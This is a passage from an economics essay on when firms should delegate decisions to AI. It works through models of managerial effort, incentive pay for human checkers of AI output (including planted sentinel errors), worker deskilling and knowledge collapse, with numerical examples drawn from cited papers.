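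Wages can also be a reason to keep human authority. Aghion and Tirole point out that staff value the right to decide, so a firm that grants it can pay them less. In the example, the manager's own payoff, net of effort, is 0.305 if he decides and 0.247 if the AI does. If one unit of that payoff is worth $1,000 to him, he would give up about $58 per vacancy to keep the decision. Many firms also need the manager to run the shop, in which case most of his wage isn't a cost of letting him choose the supervisor. The wage objection is strongest where checking the AI would be somebody's whole job.

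### Whether the firm keeps its promise

The manager works harder because he expects the retailer to accept his choice. Once he has done the work, the retailer would like to break its promise to accept it. In 288 out of 1,000 vacancies, he picks his favourite when the AI has found someone better, and the retailer would immediately gain $1,000 by overruling him.

A manager who expects this to happen will cut his effort from 0.36 to 0.12, and the retailer will lose the $144 per vacancy that his authority was worth. Leaving aside interest, breaking the promise once costs the retailer more than it gains if it expects to fill at least seven more vacancies with him. The promise becomes harder to believe as the AI improves. With an 85% AI, his authority is worth only $51 per vacancy, and the retailer would have to expect to fill about 20 more vacancies with him for keeping the promise to be worthwhile.

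Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) argue in *Informal Authority in Organizations* that a firm can't formally delegate a decision, because the boss can always overturn it. They argue that authority lower down rests instead on relational contracts, which are promises people keep because the future relationship is worth more to them than the gain from cheating.

Aghion and Tirole are more optimistic. They list things that stop a boss from interfering, such as having too many subordinates, having too little time before a decision is due, having a reputation for stepping in only on important matters, and needing several superiors to agree. An AI weakens the protection that comes from overload and urgency, because it can check every vacancy at once and always has an alternative ready. The retailer could restore some of that protection by sending the AI's ranking only to the manager, so that head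 office never learns who was passed over.

A promise not to use a better AI is even harder to keep. If the free AI succeeds half the time, α = 0.8 and b = 1, a retailer that has made this promise can raise its payoff from 0.8B to 0.9B by switching the AI on once the manager has read everything. If the manager expects this, the retailer gets only 0.7B.

### Whether anyone knows how good the AI is

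To choose between the manager and the AI, the retailer has to know which is better. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, by de Véricourt and Gurkan, shows that a supervisor may never find out whether a machine is better, even after an unlimited number of cases. Their example is a doctor who decides on biopsies with a machine's advice. She learns whether the machine was right, and changes her opinion of it, only if she goes ahead with the biopsy.

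Suppose a good machine correctly classifies 90% of sick patients and 90% of healthy ones, a bad machine manages 70% of each, and the doctor's own accuracy is in between. Her machine is good, and 10% of patients are sick. If she follows it, she will see 90 correct alarms and 90 false ones among 1,000 patients. A correct alarm is only slightly more likely from a good machine than from a bad one (90% against 70%), but a false alarm is three times as likely from a bad one, so her trust falls. Learning that the machine had rightly cleared the other 810 healthy patients would have restored it, but she never finds out because they don't have a biopsy.

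Once she no longer trusts the machine enough to follow it, she uses her own judgement and biopsies some patients it cleared. Some of these biopsies show that the machine was right, so her trust recovers and the cycle begins again. With these figures, the cycle never ends if fewer than about a third of patients are sick.

The opposite mistake, trusting the worse machine, can be permanent. If 700 of 1,000 patients are sick and she follows the bad machine, it produces 490 correct alarms and 90 false ones, which on balance count in its favour. She doesn't examine the 210 sick patients it misses, so she may end up certain that it is the better machine.

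None of this requires people to dislike machines, although dislike is often given as the reason they overrule them. A retailer has the same difficulty when hiring, because it sees how the people it hired turn out but not how the people it rejected would have done. In ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* (2023), Gurkan advises learning from the machine "constantly, not just selectively". The retailer could do this by recording the AI's choice for every vacancy and hiring that person for a random sample of vacancies. Doctors can't easily do the same, because they would have to biopsy people they believe to be healthy.

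*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a policy that keeps adjusting the AI's authority as evidence about its performance comes in. This is better than fixing authority permanently, but it will fail in the same way if the evidence comes only from cases where someone acted and nothing corrects for the cases where no one did.

A mistake about who should decide costs little, at least near the point where authority should pass from the manager to the AI. In the 80% example, giving the AI the decision too early costs $144 per vacancy. If the AI's true success rate is 90%, leaving the manager in charge costs $54, and at 95% it costs $171.

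### Effort now and skill later

The model covers a single decision, with no effect on later ones. If the retailer took the decision away from the manager for five years and then gave it back, his effort would go straight from 0.12 to 0.36, and that effort would be no harder for him than before. So the model can't support the claim that people lose their skill beside an AI. It also leaves out the value of practice. If the manager needs to keep choosing supervisors to keep his skill at it, the retailer gains more than the $144 by leaving him in charge.

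## Can pay or job design keep people attentive instead?

So far the model has left out money, so the retailer could get effort from its manager only by letting him decide. If he responds to money, a bonus can work better. In the 80% example, suppose the AI decides and one unit of the manager's payoff is again worth $1,000. The retailer now promises him $3,000 whenever the AI finds nobody and he fills the job with someone who turns out well. His effort rises from 0.12 to 0.72. After paying the bonus, the retailer gets about $8,860 per vacancy, compared with $8,220 without it and $8,360 if the manager decides.

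This works because the retailer can see when the AI has failed. If the AI always gives an answer, nobody knows which answers are wrong until someone checks. The retailer might then pay for correct final results, but most of those will be the AI's work.

### The human-AI contracting paradox

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of their research, the pay needed for consistent oversight rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable.

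Suppose the retailer has an AI that reads suppliers' invoices and enters the amounts, and a clerk who checks the entries. The clerk finds checking tedious but, unlike the manager, has no favourites. The AI gets an invoice wrong with probability d. If the clerk puts in effort e, which gives her disutility c(e), she catches an error with probability q(e). An entry is wrong after checking only if the AI made an error and she missed it, so final accuracy is 1 − d(1 − q(e)).

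The retailer pays her w for each entry that is correct in the end. A little more effort raises her chance of getting w by d·q′(e), so she adds effort until

w·d·q′(e) = c′(e), which means w = c′(e) / (d·q′(e))

Her effort raises her pay only when there is an error to catch. If c′/q′ is 10 cents, the bonus per correct invoice must be $1 when the AI errs 10% of the time, $10 at 1%, and $100 at 0.1%.

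Whether that is worth paying depends on the damage an error does. For simplicity, suppose the clerk either checks an invoice or doesn't. A check takes effort she values at 8 cents and catches 80% of errors, so the ratio is again 10 cents. Each missed error costs the retailer $1,000. The last three columns show the retailer's total cost per invoice, including the cost of missed errors.

| AI's error rate | Bonus per correct invoice | Nobody checks | Retailer pays the bonus | Retailer can see her checking and pays 8 cents |
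|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1 | $100.00 | $20.98 | $20.08 |
| 2% | $5 | $20.00 | $8.98 | $4.08 |
| 1% | $10 | $10.00 | $11.98 | $2.08 |
| 0.1% | $100 | $1.00 | $100.18 | $0.28 |

At a 2% error rate, the retailer should pay the bonus. At 1%, it should let the errors through, which costs $10 per invoice, about a dollar more than its total cost with the worse AI. So it should turn down the upgrade unless the new error rate is below about 0.9%. The Wharton summary lists the same reactions: firms may limit or delay their use of advanced AI, accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

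The loss needed to justify the bonus rises a hundredfold each time the error rate falls tenfold, from about $12 at a 10% error rate to $1,250 at 1% and $125,000 at 0.1%. At the same three error rates, checking is worth the effort for losses of only $1, $10 and $100.

### Is the paradox as general as it looks?

The bonus is expensive because the clerk also collects it for the AI's work. At a 1% error rate, she gets nearly $10 per invoice for 8 cents' worth of effort, and economists call the excess a rent. *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) describes a similar free-riding effect in finance, where better AI makes an investment more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks, which raises the worker's rent.

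Fines would remove the rent. At a 1% error rate, the retailer could pay a flat 10 cents per invoice and charge the clerk $10 for each error that gets through. If she checks, she can expect to lose 2 cents per invoice in fines and keep 8 cents for her effort. At a 0.1% error rate, the fine would have to be $100, and few clerks would accept that for a 10-cent task. The threat of dismissal may be the closest practical substitute. If her job is worth $5,000 more to her than the next best one, a 2% chance of losing it for each missed error has the same effect as a $100 fine.

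Yin, Su and Li (*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, 2026) rule out fines and ask whether a better-designed bonus would help. They prove that if pay is proportional to the number of correct answers, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/d. Spot checks don't change this, because a retailer that inspects and pays for only a tenth of the invoices has to make the bonus ten times as large.

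The payment also has to grow without limit as the error rate approaches zero under any rule based only on which final answers are correct, including rules that compare workers with one another. In this general case, however, the guaranteed growth is only logarithmic. When the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, the minimum payment rises tenfold under proportional pay, but by only half under the general result if workers are indifferent to risk.

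A better contract could reward the clerk for a whole batch of invoices. With an AI that errs 0.1% of the time, the retailer could offer a $178 bonus for 1,000 invoices with no errors. A clerk who checks them all would earn the bonus 82% of the time, and one who checks none would earn it 37% of the time, which is just enough of a difference to make checking worthwhile. The expected cost is about 15 cents per invoice, instead of $100. But the batch has to get longer as the AI improves, or the bonus starts to rise again. A clerk who learns of a missed error before finishing the batch also has no reason to check the rest.

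A simpler remedy is to record the AI's original entries and reward the clerk only for errors she corrects. At a 1% error rate, the reward would be $10 per correction, but she would earn it on only 0.8% of invoices, so it would cost an average of 8 cents per invoice. At 0.1%, the reward would be $100 and the average cost would still be 8 cents. Yin and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this scheme, because the pay depends on the AI's answer as well as the final one. The retailer has to verify only the entries she changed.

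The paradox therefore applies only to firms that reward a correct result regardless of who produced it and can't impose large penalties. Rewarding corrections may also fail when errors are rare. At an error rate of 0.1%, a clerk who checks every invoice finds an error about once in 1,250 invoices, and she may well give up before finding one.

### Planting errors

Yin and colleagues' own solution is to give people more errors to find. In a random share ρ of tasks, called sentinel tasks, the firm makes the AI show a wrong answer, and it pays a bonus b for each one the worker corrects. If the worker is indifferent to risk, her effort satisfies

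ρ·b·q′(e) = c′(e)

If the retailer plants errors in 5% of invoices and pays the clerk $2 for each one corrected, it spends 8 cents per invoice on these payments, whatever the AI's own error rate. With an AI that errs 1% of the time, the retailer's total cost is about $2.08 per invoice, plus the cost of preparing the planted errors.

The firm must know the right answer to each planted case and control what the worker sees. It can alter correct AI answers, which is easy on a large scale but may produce errors that look artificial. Or it can reuse real AI mistakes that people have corrected, which look natural but are limited in number. If the worker can recognise planted cases without checking them, she can check only those carefully.

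The paper tests the scheme on data from a US election survey and on protein data. The scheme reaches the same statistical precision as the alternatives with about 80% less money on the survey data and 70% less on the protein data. But the workers were simulated and responded to the bonus exactly as the model assumes, so the savings still have to be tested on real people.

Planted errors suit work the firm can intercept before it takes effect, such as invoices awaiting payment. A hospital would need a very reliable way to withdraw a false diagnosis before anyone treated the patient. In hiring, the retailer would struggle to plant an error, because it may take years to learn who the best applicant was.

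### A bonus for thinking alone

*When Thinking Pays Off* tries rewarding people for reaching the right answer without the AI. The bonus makes up for the effort of thinking when it equals the amount a person would give up to avoid that effort, divided by their chance of being right. Someone who would give up $2 to avoid thinking and is right 85% of the time needs a bonus of $2.35.

The paper's experiment had 180 online participants in three groups of 60. They had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and either accepted the answer or classified the photograph themselves. One group earned 6p per correct answer. Another earned 3p per correct answer, plus 3p if they had classified the photograph themselves. The last group earned 3p per correct answer, plus 6p if they had classified the photograph themselves and the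 AI had low confidence.

| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus where the AI is unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy on images where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses had a large effect on how often people accepted the AI's answer. Some of the extra "solving" was fake, since several participants wrote that they chose to solve an image and then gave the AI's answer to collect the bonus. Others who did this may have honestly agreed with the AI.

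The effect on accuracy is much less certain. Overall accuracy differed by about a tenth of a standard deviation, which could easily be chance with 60 people per group. The paper reports these differences as highly significant in weighted tests, but its t-values are around ten times what effects of that size would normally give in groups this small. The gain is larger on images where people usually beat the AI, which is where the theory predicts one, but confirming it would also take a bigger experiment. People with the targeted bonus also worked more slowly. Multiplying accuracy by images completed gives roughly 15 correct answers in five minutes, compared with 16 without a bonus.

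To set such a bonus well, a firm has to know how much effort thinking takes, how often the person would be right without the AI, and whether the AI's confidence matches its accuracy. It also has to observe whether the person thought independently, but the experiment could record only which button people clicked.

### Showing people less of the AI's answer

A firm can stop people from copying an AI's answer by not showing it to them. Lu and Tomlin (2025) study whether to share AI predictions in demand forecasting. As *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* summarises their work, giving managers a prediction machine may reduce their forecasting effort, so a firm must weigh the benefit of sharing the AI's information against the loss of motivation.

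Suppose a shop's weekly umbrella sales typically differ from the usual figure by 20, and the AI's forecast is typically off by 10. By asking around about local events, the manager could make a forecast without the AI that is typically off by about 14. Both forecasts start from the usual figure, so their errors partly overlap, and combining them reduces the typical error only from 10 to 9.

The retailer pays the manager a dollar for each point she takes off the average squared error. Without the AI's forecast, asking around cuts the error from 400 to 200 and earns her $200. With the forecast, asking around cuts it from 100 to 80 and earns her $20. If she needs at least $50 to make the effort worthwhile, she asks around only when she can't see the AI's forecast.

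The retailer could show her a blurred version of the AI's forecast, which is typically off by 13. She would then be barely willing to ask around, and her final forecast would be off by 11, which is worse than the AI alone. The retailer does better if it hides the AI's forecast, collects hers, and combines the two at head office. This requires a record of her forecast and of actual sales, and it fails if she can get a similar AI forecast on her phone. People could also use their phones to get around a rule that withholds the AI in some cases so that they can practise.

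### Choosing the AI and the pay together

A firm that sets pay and buys the AI separately can end up with an accurate AI that is expensive to supervise. *The Scaling Paradox* cites work by Guan, Qi and Wang (2025) in which the machine that is most accurate on its own may not give the best overall performance, because people respond to it. In the invoice example, if the retailer can pay only for correct results, the best error rate above 1% is about 2.2%.

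But the retailer may also be able to choose where the AI makes its mistakes. Suppose the AI gets 1% of invoices wrong overall, but 90% of its errors are on handwritten invoices, which make up 10% of the total. Its error rate on those is 9%, so a bonus of $1.11 is enough to make the clerk check them. The retailer pays no bonus on the rest and accepts the few errors there. Its total cost is $2.91 per invoice, instead of $10 when the same number of errors is spread evenly. This works only if the retailer knows the error rate for each kind of invoice and the clerk can tell the kinds apart. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, the fact-checking study by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, also favours automating only the cases where the AI is confident.

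*The Scaling Paradox* proposes charging workers for part of the AI's running cost. In its model, workers divide limited time among projects, so if they have to pay for each one, they take on fewer and put more effort into each. The firm needs to measure only how much they use the AI. But if the firm charges too much, workers stop using the AI, so the policy works best when the AI is cheap.

The paper's other proposal is to correct what workers believe about the AI. This reliably raises profit if workers overrate the AI, but can lower profit if they underrate it slightly. For example, if running the AI on a project costs a tenth of what a success is worth, and the AI alone fails 45% of the time, the firm gets exactly the effort it wants from workers who believe that it fails 50% of the time, so correcting them would lower profit. To correct beliefs, the firm also needs to know the true failure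 rate, which de Véricourt and Gurkan showed can be hard to learn.

### Paying for the checking itself

If the firm can observe checking, it can pay workers directly for it, as in the last column of the invoice table. How much this achieves depends on how good people are at checking. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task herself, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and check the result. In its illustrative example, the AI is right 65% of the time and the worker 75%. The institution has more at stake in the outcome than the worker does.

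With those figures, a worker whose cost of doing the task herself is 2.5 produces work worth 6.75 to the institution when she doesn't use the AI. She would rather use it, and if she is poor at finding errors, she doesn't check its work and the institution gets 4.9. A colleague who is better at finding errors does check, and the institution gets 7.3. Paying the weaker checker about 0.5 to check as thoroughly as she can raises the institution's payoff to only 5.6, so it would do better to have her do the task without the AI.

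Small differences between workers can also have large effects. Among those who wouldn't check, a worker whose own cost is 1.39 does every task herself, while one whose cost is 1.41 gives every task to the AI. The institution's payoff is about 7.1 with the first worker and 4.9 with the second. A manager watching average performance could easily miss that such a small difference caused the drop.

Firms can rarely observe attention directly. They can log whether the clerk opened the original invoice and for how long, but if they pay for that, they may get open invoices and little reading. Making checks easier avoids this problem. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on how people check AI advice, finds more reliable effects from response features that make checking easier. In one study, by contrast, explanations made people rely more on incorrect answers.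 For the clerk, a link from each entry to the right line of the invoice might halve the effort of a check and therefore the bonus. The bonus would still grow tenfold each time the AI's error rate fell tenfold.

### Giving up on attention

A firm may also redesign the job so that it no longer requires much effort. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, assume that AI makes acceptable work much easier and excellent work only a little easier. The difference in effort between the two then grows, so the firm has to pay more to get excellent work.

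Suppose a day's output is worth $300 if it is good and nothing otherwise. Hard work always produces good output, and minimal effort does so 60% of the time. Hard work costs the worker $100 in effort, and minimal effort costs $50. The worker could earn $20 a day elsewhere, net of effort. To make hard work worthwhile, the firm must pay $125 for good output, which is the extra cost of working hard ($50) divided by the extra chance of success (0.4). The firm then keeps $175.

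Now suppose an AI cuts the worker's cost of hard work to $80 and of minimal effort to $10. The pay needed for hard work rises to $175, which leaves the firm with $125. The firm expects to keep $150 if it pays a flat $30 and accepts minimal effort, so it switches. It now earns $25 a day less than before the AI, and the worker's gain after effort has fallen from $25 to $20. To choose between the two jobs, the firm needs only to see the output and know roughly what effort costs. Fahn and colleagues find that workers who can adopt the AI without permission will do so even when both sides end up worse off.

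## What changes when skill takes years to build?

A worker who slacks in one of Fahn and colleagues' bad jobs could start working hard again the next day, but someone who has let an AI do most of the job for five years may no longer know how to do it. If skill depends on practice, how much work a firm gives the AI today also affects what its staff can do later. The firm may then want to keep some work from the AI even if its staff never slack.

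### Trading skill for output

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model one worker and whoever sets how much AI she uses. Suppose the retailer has an analyst who forecasts sales, and the head of her department decides what share of the work, u, goes to the AI. If her skill is S, her output is

(1 − u)S + (a + cS − du)u

She produces (1 − u)S herself, and the rest comes from using the AI. The AI adds a whoever uses it, c measures how much more it adds in skilled hands, and d makes each further bit of use less productive. Her skill changes at the rate

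dS/dt = κS̄(1 − u) − κS

S̄ is the level she would reach if she did all the work herself, and κ is the speed at which she both learns and forgets. If u stays the same, her skill drifts towards S̄(1 − u). The department head wants the highest total output over time, but discounts later output at a rate r per year. A rate of 0.1 corresponds roughly to planning ten years ahead, and 0.33 to planning three.

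Let a, c, d and S̄ all equal 1, and let κ be 0.3. Output is then S + u − u², so a department head who cared only about today would set u at 0.5. Looking ahead, he also counts the skill that each unit of AI use destroys, which costs κ/(r + κ) in later output. At r = 0.1 that is 0.75, and the best choice is

u = (1 − 0.75)/2 = 0.125

The table compares this with what less patient department heads would choose.

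| | No AI | Plans ten years ahead | Plans three years ahead | Cares only about today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work given to the AI | 0 | 0.125 | 0.262 | 0.5 |
| Output just after adoption | 1 | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.25 |
| Skill in the long run | 1 | 0.875 | 0.738 | 0.5 |
| Output in the long run | 1 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Years until output falls below 1 | – | 6.9 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| Total value of output at r = 0.1 | 10 | 10.16 | 9.97 | 8.75 |

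The patient department head uses a quarter as much AI as the one who cares only about today. So concern for skill alone can lead a firm to restrict AI quite severely, even when there is no effort problem.

He still lets her skill fall. Output jumps from 1 to about 1.11, stays above 1 for almost seven years, and settles at about 0.98. The early gains are worth more to him than the later losses, so the total value to him is 10.16 instead of 10. Warning him about deskilling would not change his decision, because he knew exactly what would happen when he made it.

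In this model, a firm does less to protect skills that take longer to build. If κ is 0.1 instead of 0.3, the analyst takes about seven years, rather than 2.3, to recover half of any lost skill. But her skill also fades more slowly, so the damage comes later and counts for less. The same patient department head therefore doubles the AI's share to 0.25, and output eventually settles at 0.94.

Whether output falls in the long run depends on a. With the other values unchanged, the patient department head doesn't use the AI if a is below 0.75. Between 0.75 and 1.25, he uses it and output ends up lower than before. Above 1.25, he uses it and output ends up higher. Caosun and Aral suggest that output would end up lower in entry-level financial analysis and higher for experienced doctors using diagnostic AI, but these are guesses.

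### The augmentation trap

Caosun and Aral say a worker is in the "augmentation trap" if, judged over her whole career and by her own discount rate, she would have been better off had the AI never existed. An eventual fall in output is not enough to meet that definition. She can't be in the trap if she sets her own AI use and weighs the future consistently, because she could always have chosen not to use it.

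The analyst can end up worse off than without AI if somebody less patient chooses for her. In the example, she plans ten years ahead and would pick 0.125. A department head who expects to move on in three years picks 0.262, and her total falls to 9.97, just below the 10 she would have had without AI. His choice is reasonable from his own point of view, since output doesn't drop below its old level until a year and a half after he has left. With these figures, she ends up worse off if his horizon is shorter than about 3.3 years.

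The analyst may also value her skill for reasons that the firm ignores, such as side projects or the chance of another job. Suppose the department head is as patient as the analyst and sets the AI's share at 0.125. The analyst is still in the trap if each unit of skill is worth more than about 0.17 a year to her outside this job.

The analyst's loss under the three-year department head is only 0.3%, and the model measures her welfare by her output. If she were on a fixed salary, the loss would affect her only if her pay or prospects eventually depended on her skill. She could also be the impatient one, if her promotion depends on this quarter's forecasts.

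In the April version of the paper, AI can also split a team permanently if it helps unskilled workers much more than skilled ones (c well below 1). In an example where potential skill is 5, workers who start below 1.67 hand everything to the AI and lose all their skill, while those who start above 1.67 reach 5. But 1.67 is the threshold for someone who ignores future skill completely, which doesn't fit the stated discount rate of 0.1. At that rate, a complete beginner who practises without AI produces output worth 25 in total, against 15 if the AI does everything, so a patient manager would choose practice. For a manager with a three-year horizon, the totals are 3.5 and 4.5, so that manager would choose automation.

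Caosun and Aral's main remedies follow from this. A firm could tie part of a manager's bonus to what the staff can do several years later. It could also have people regularly work without the AI, both to practise and to test their skill. The test is useful because output rises at first whether or not adoption is beneficial in the long run. Or the firm could ask an analyst for her own draft before she sees the AI's version, which reduces output now but makes the result depend more on her judgement.

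### Keeping a fallback

The AI in that model never breaks down, so nobody needs the analyst as a fallback. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, study a firm that does need one. Their model has two periods and separates the quality of the AI's output when it works, Q, from the probability that it fails, f. The firm chooses how closely to involve a worker of skill s, from h = 0 (the AI works alone) to h = 1. The paper concentrates on workers less skilled than the AI, whose involvement lowers output while the AI is working:

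AI works: Q − δh(Q − s)

AI fails: s

Here δ measures how much the worker's involvement changes the result. Involvement also builds skill, which in the next period will be

s + (1 − f)(h(φf + γ) − γ)(Q − s)

where φ is the speed of learning and γ the speed of erosion. People learn fastest from an AI that fails about half the time, since they need a working AI to learn from and failures to practise on. Skill holds steady if h equals γ/(φf + γ). With γ at 0.3 and φ at 0.5, a worker has to be involved in 57% of the work if the AI fails 45% of the time, in 92% if it fails 5% of the time, and in 98% if it fails 1% of the time. So the more rarely the AI fails, the more it costs to have someone ready for the failure.

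If workers can't change employer, the firm involves them only to have a better fallback in the second period. It sets a single skill target and helps workers below the target move towards it, so the least skilled get the most practice. In one of the paper's examples, the AI starts with a quality of 0.5 and fails 45% of the time in the first period and 35% in the second. The target is then about 0.25. Workers with skill below 0.22 get full involvement, those above 0.29 get none, and those in between get just enough to reach the target.

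Raising the AI's quality in the second period doesn't change the firm's skill target, because by then the worker's skill matters only when the AI fails, but making the AI more reliable lowers it. If the failure rate in the second period were 20% instead of 35%, the target would drop almost to zero, and the firm would let every worker's skill erode even though it still expected to need workers for one task in five. But in this model the firm loses only the revenue from a task that is handled badly. A hospital or an airline has far more to lose from a failure and would presumably maintain much more skill.

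### Skills that workers can take elsewhere

The economist Gary Becker showed in 1962 that employers won't pay for training that is equally useful to other employers, because workers can leave and take the skill with them. Suppose the retailer could give its analyst more practice at a cost of $5,000 in lost output, and this would make her worth $8,000 more to any retailer. Competitors would then offer her up to $8,000 more, and her employer would have to match them or lose her. Either way, it wouldn't recover the $5,000.

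Becker concluded that the worker would pay instead, by accepting a lower wage while she learned. Where salary bands rule that out, or she can't afford it, she may not get the practice. Skills useful to only one employer, such as knowing which of the retailer's suppliers deliver late, don't have this problem, because no other employer would pay for them.

Singh and colleagues add competition for workers as an opposing incentive. They suppose that two identical firms pay the same market wage for the same skill, so neither can outbid the other. Workers choose between them partly by personal taste and partly by what each job will teach them, so a firm can attract workers by offering practice. It may therefore involve workers whom the AI outperforms, even in the final period, when it will have no later need for them as a fallback.

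Mobility can also shift practice from the least skilled workers to the most skilled of those below the AI's level. In this model, the output lost and the skill gained are both proportional to the gap between the worker and the AI, so the firm gives up the same amount of output for a given gain in skill, whoever the worker is. But wages rise faster at higher levels of skill. With the wage curve in the paper's examples, the pay increase from the same small gain in skill is about 15% larger for someone at 0.4 than for someone at 0.2. For a firm whose workers can't leave, that means a bigger wage bill, but when workers can choose between employers, it gives them a reason to join.

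Singh and colleagues prove this reversal for the final period, when a firm has no fallback to build. It also requires that skilled workers bring in enough profit to be worth attracting, and that workers care enough about what they learn. If they care only a little, Becker's problem dominates, and firms give less practice in the first period than a firm whose workers can't leave would.

Two identical firms can end up in different roles, with one training people and the other hiring them afterwards. In the paper's example, the firm that hires trained people earns 7.73 per worker, while the firm that trains them earns 7.47. The AI in that example fails 72% of the time at first and 48% later, so the example doesn't describe a system to which a firm would hand most of its work.

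In Caosun and Aral's model, an analyst with many possible employers has more to lose from a job that erodes her skill. If she can credibly threaten to leave, she may get the department head to use less AI. If she has no say, her outside opportunities only make the trap more likely, because the firm ignores them.

### When the AI is tempting

A worker who decides how much to use AI is safe from the trap only if ignoring the AI is easy. *Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) drops the assumption that it is easy. It models a junior researcher who chooses between a short project with an immediate reward and a long one with a larger reward in the next period. She can do either herself or delegate it to an AI. The AI makes success more likely while she is unskilled, but she becomes skilled only by working without it. Passing up an immediate reward takes self-control, and the effort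 this takes rises with the square of the reward.

For example, suppose that a successful short project pays 1 now and a successful long one pays an amount worth 2 today. She succeeds half the time alone and 80% of the time with the AI. If the cost of self-control is 1.5 times the square of the reward she passes up, her payoffs in the current period are:

| | Short project | Long project |
|---|---|---|
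| No AI exists | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| AI available, but she works alone | 0.365 | 0.04 |
| AI available, and she uses it | 0.8 | 0.64 |

Without AI, she does the long project. Once the AI is available, she could get an expected payoff of 0.8 immediately, and resisting this temptation makes the long project without AI almost worthless to her. If she cares little about the future, she does the short project with the AI and stays unskilled. If she values the next period at more than about 69% of this one, she avoids the AI to become skilled, but still does the short project instead of the long one. In that case, the AI's availability makes her worse off even though she never uses it.

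The switch between projects depends on self-control getting harder faster than the temptation grows. If the difficulty grew only in proportion to the temptation, she would keep choosing the long project whenever she worked without the AI, though having the AI available would still make her worse off. Fudenberg and Levine also find cases where AI leads someone to learn a skill they otherwise wouldn't have, because the temptation makes staying unskilled less comfortable.

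The model gives employers a reason to withhold AI from trainees entirely for a time, because trainees who were free to ignore it would still be tempted to use it. Fudenberg and Levine suggest training rules and staged access.

### Tipping points

People don't always plan their use of AI, and may just use it more when it seems to do better than they do. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a learner who behaves this way. Delegating reduces the learner's skill, which makes the AI look better by comparison and leads to more delegating. Practice builds skill, which leads to less delegating and more practice. The learner ends up either fully skilled and delegating nothing, or with no skill and delegating everything, and a small difference at the start can determine which.

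Suppose a learner has a skill of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and her AI is equally good. With the paper's default rate of erosion, the tipping point is at one third of the work. She slides towards full dependence if she starts by delegating more than that, and recovers if she delegates less. With an AI of quality 0.8, her tipping point is one ninth or lower. A better AI therefore leads more people into dependence, and beginners are most at risk.

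If a firm fixes the share of work delegated to AI, the spiral can't start. At a constant 30%, skill settles at about 0.54, whatever its starting level. This gives the firm a reason to cap AI use even if it doesn't know how skilled each person is.

Huang and Vishnoi also prove that a learner whose AI starts out better than she is will eventually perform worse than she would have without it. This result depends on their assumption that people, with enough practice, reach perfect performance and overtake any AI. If the AI is better than a person can ever become, losing skill lowers performance only when the AI is unavailable or wrong.

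Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, asks when a whole group would go back to working without AI. People in this model copy colleagues who seem to be doing better. An expert's work is worth 1 and AI-assisted work is worth b. Experts adopt AI only if b is above 1. But once everyone has lost their skill, with the paper's default speeds, the group goes back only if b falls below about 0.32. The first person to stop using AI has no skill left, and usually returns to AI before becoming good enough for anyone to copy.

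A temporary advantage, such as a period of low prices, can therefore leave a group dependent on AI long after the advantage ends. The point at which the group goes back depends on how fast people relearn, not on how fast they forgot. If they relearn twice as fast, the group goes back once b falls below 0.49. So a firm that wants to be able to reverse its decision might do better to keep people who can teach the skill than to try to slow its loss.

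### Knowledge that nobody owns

Even a patient worker with perfect self-control may practise less than is best for society, because other people also benefit from what she learns. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) distinguishes general knowledge, such as how bonds and shares work, from knowledge of one's own situation, such as how much risk one can bear. A good decision needs both. Someone who studies an investment gains both at once, and a little of the general knowledge reaches everyone else.

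An AI that gives good personal advice removes much of the reason to study. People make better decisions today but add less to the general knowledge that everyone will draw on later. Effort is also less useful when there is less general knowledge, so people study even less. If effort responds strongly enough and the AI is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually disappears, even though the personal advice remains excellent. Welfare is highest at some intermediate level of accuracy, so deliberately making the advice less precise could benefit society. Better ways of pooling what people learn always help.

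In an extension of their model, Acemoglu and colleagues find that general knowledge does not collapse completely if AI can add to it without human effort ("synthetic data"). How much is lost depends on how well the AI's discoveries replace those that people would have made.

Something like the first stage of this may have happened to Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) reports that people posted more than 200,000 new questions a month at the site's peak in 2014, 3,862 in December 2025 and about 1,400 in July 2026. The decline began before language models existed, so AI can't be the whole explanation. Fewer public questions don't prove that programmers know less.

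### What has been measured

Researchers have measured how much AI raises output in the short run, and for whom. Among customer support staff, for example, it raised output by 14% on average and by 34% for the least experienced. The quantities that matter most in this section are much less certain.

Caosun and Aral say that a and c cannot be observed directly, and suggest looking at who uses the AI most. Heavy use by experienced staff would indicate a high c, and heavy use by beginners a low c. Their κ of 0.3 is an illustration, but it can be checked roughly against a Polish study of endoscopists. The endoscopists' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% in the three months before AI came into routine use to 22.4% in the three months after, a relative fall of 21% (with a statistical range of roughly 6% to 37%). At a κ of 0.3, even three months of total reliance would reduce skill by only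 7%. Skill may therefore fade faster than the example assumes, but the estimate is too imprecise to be sure, and a detection rate reflects attention as well as skill.

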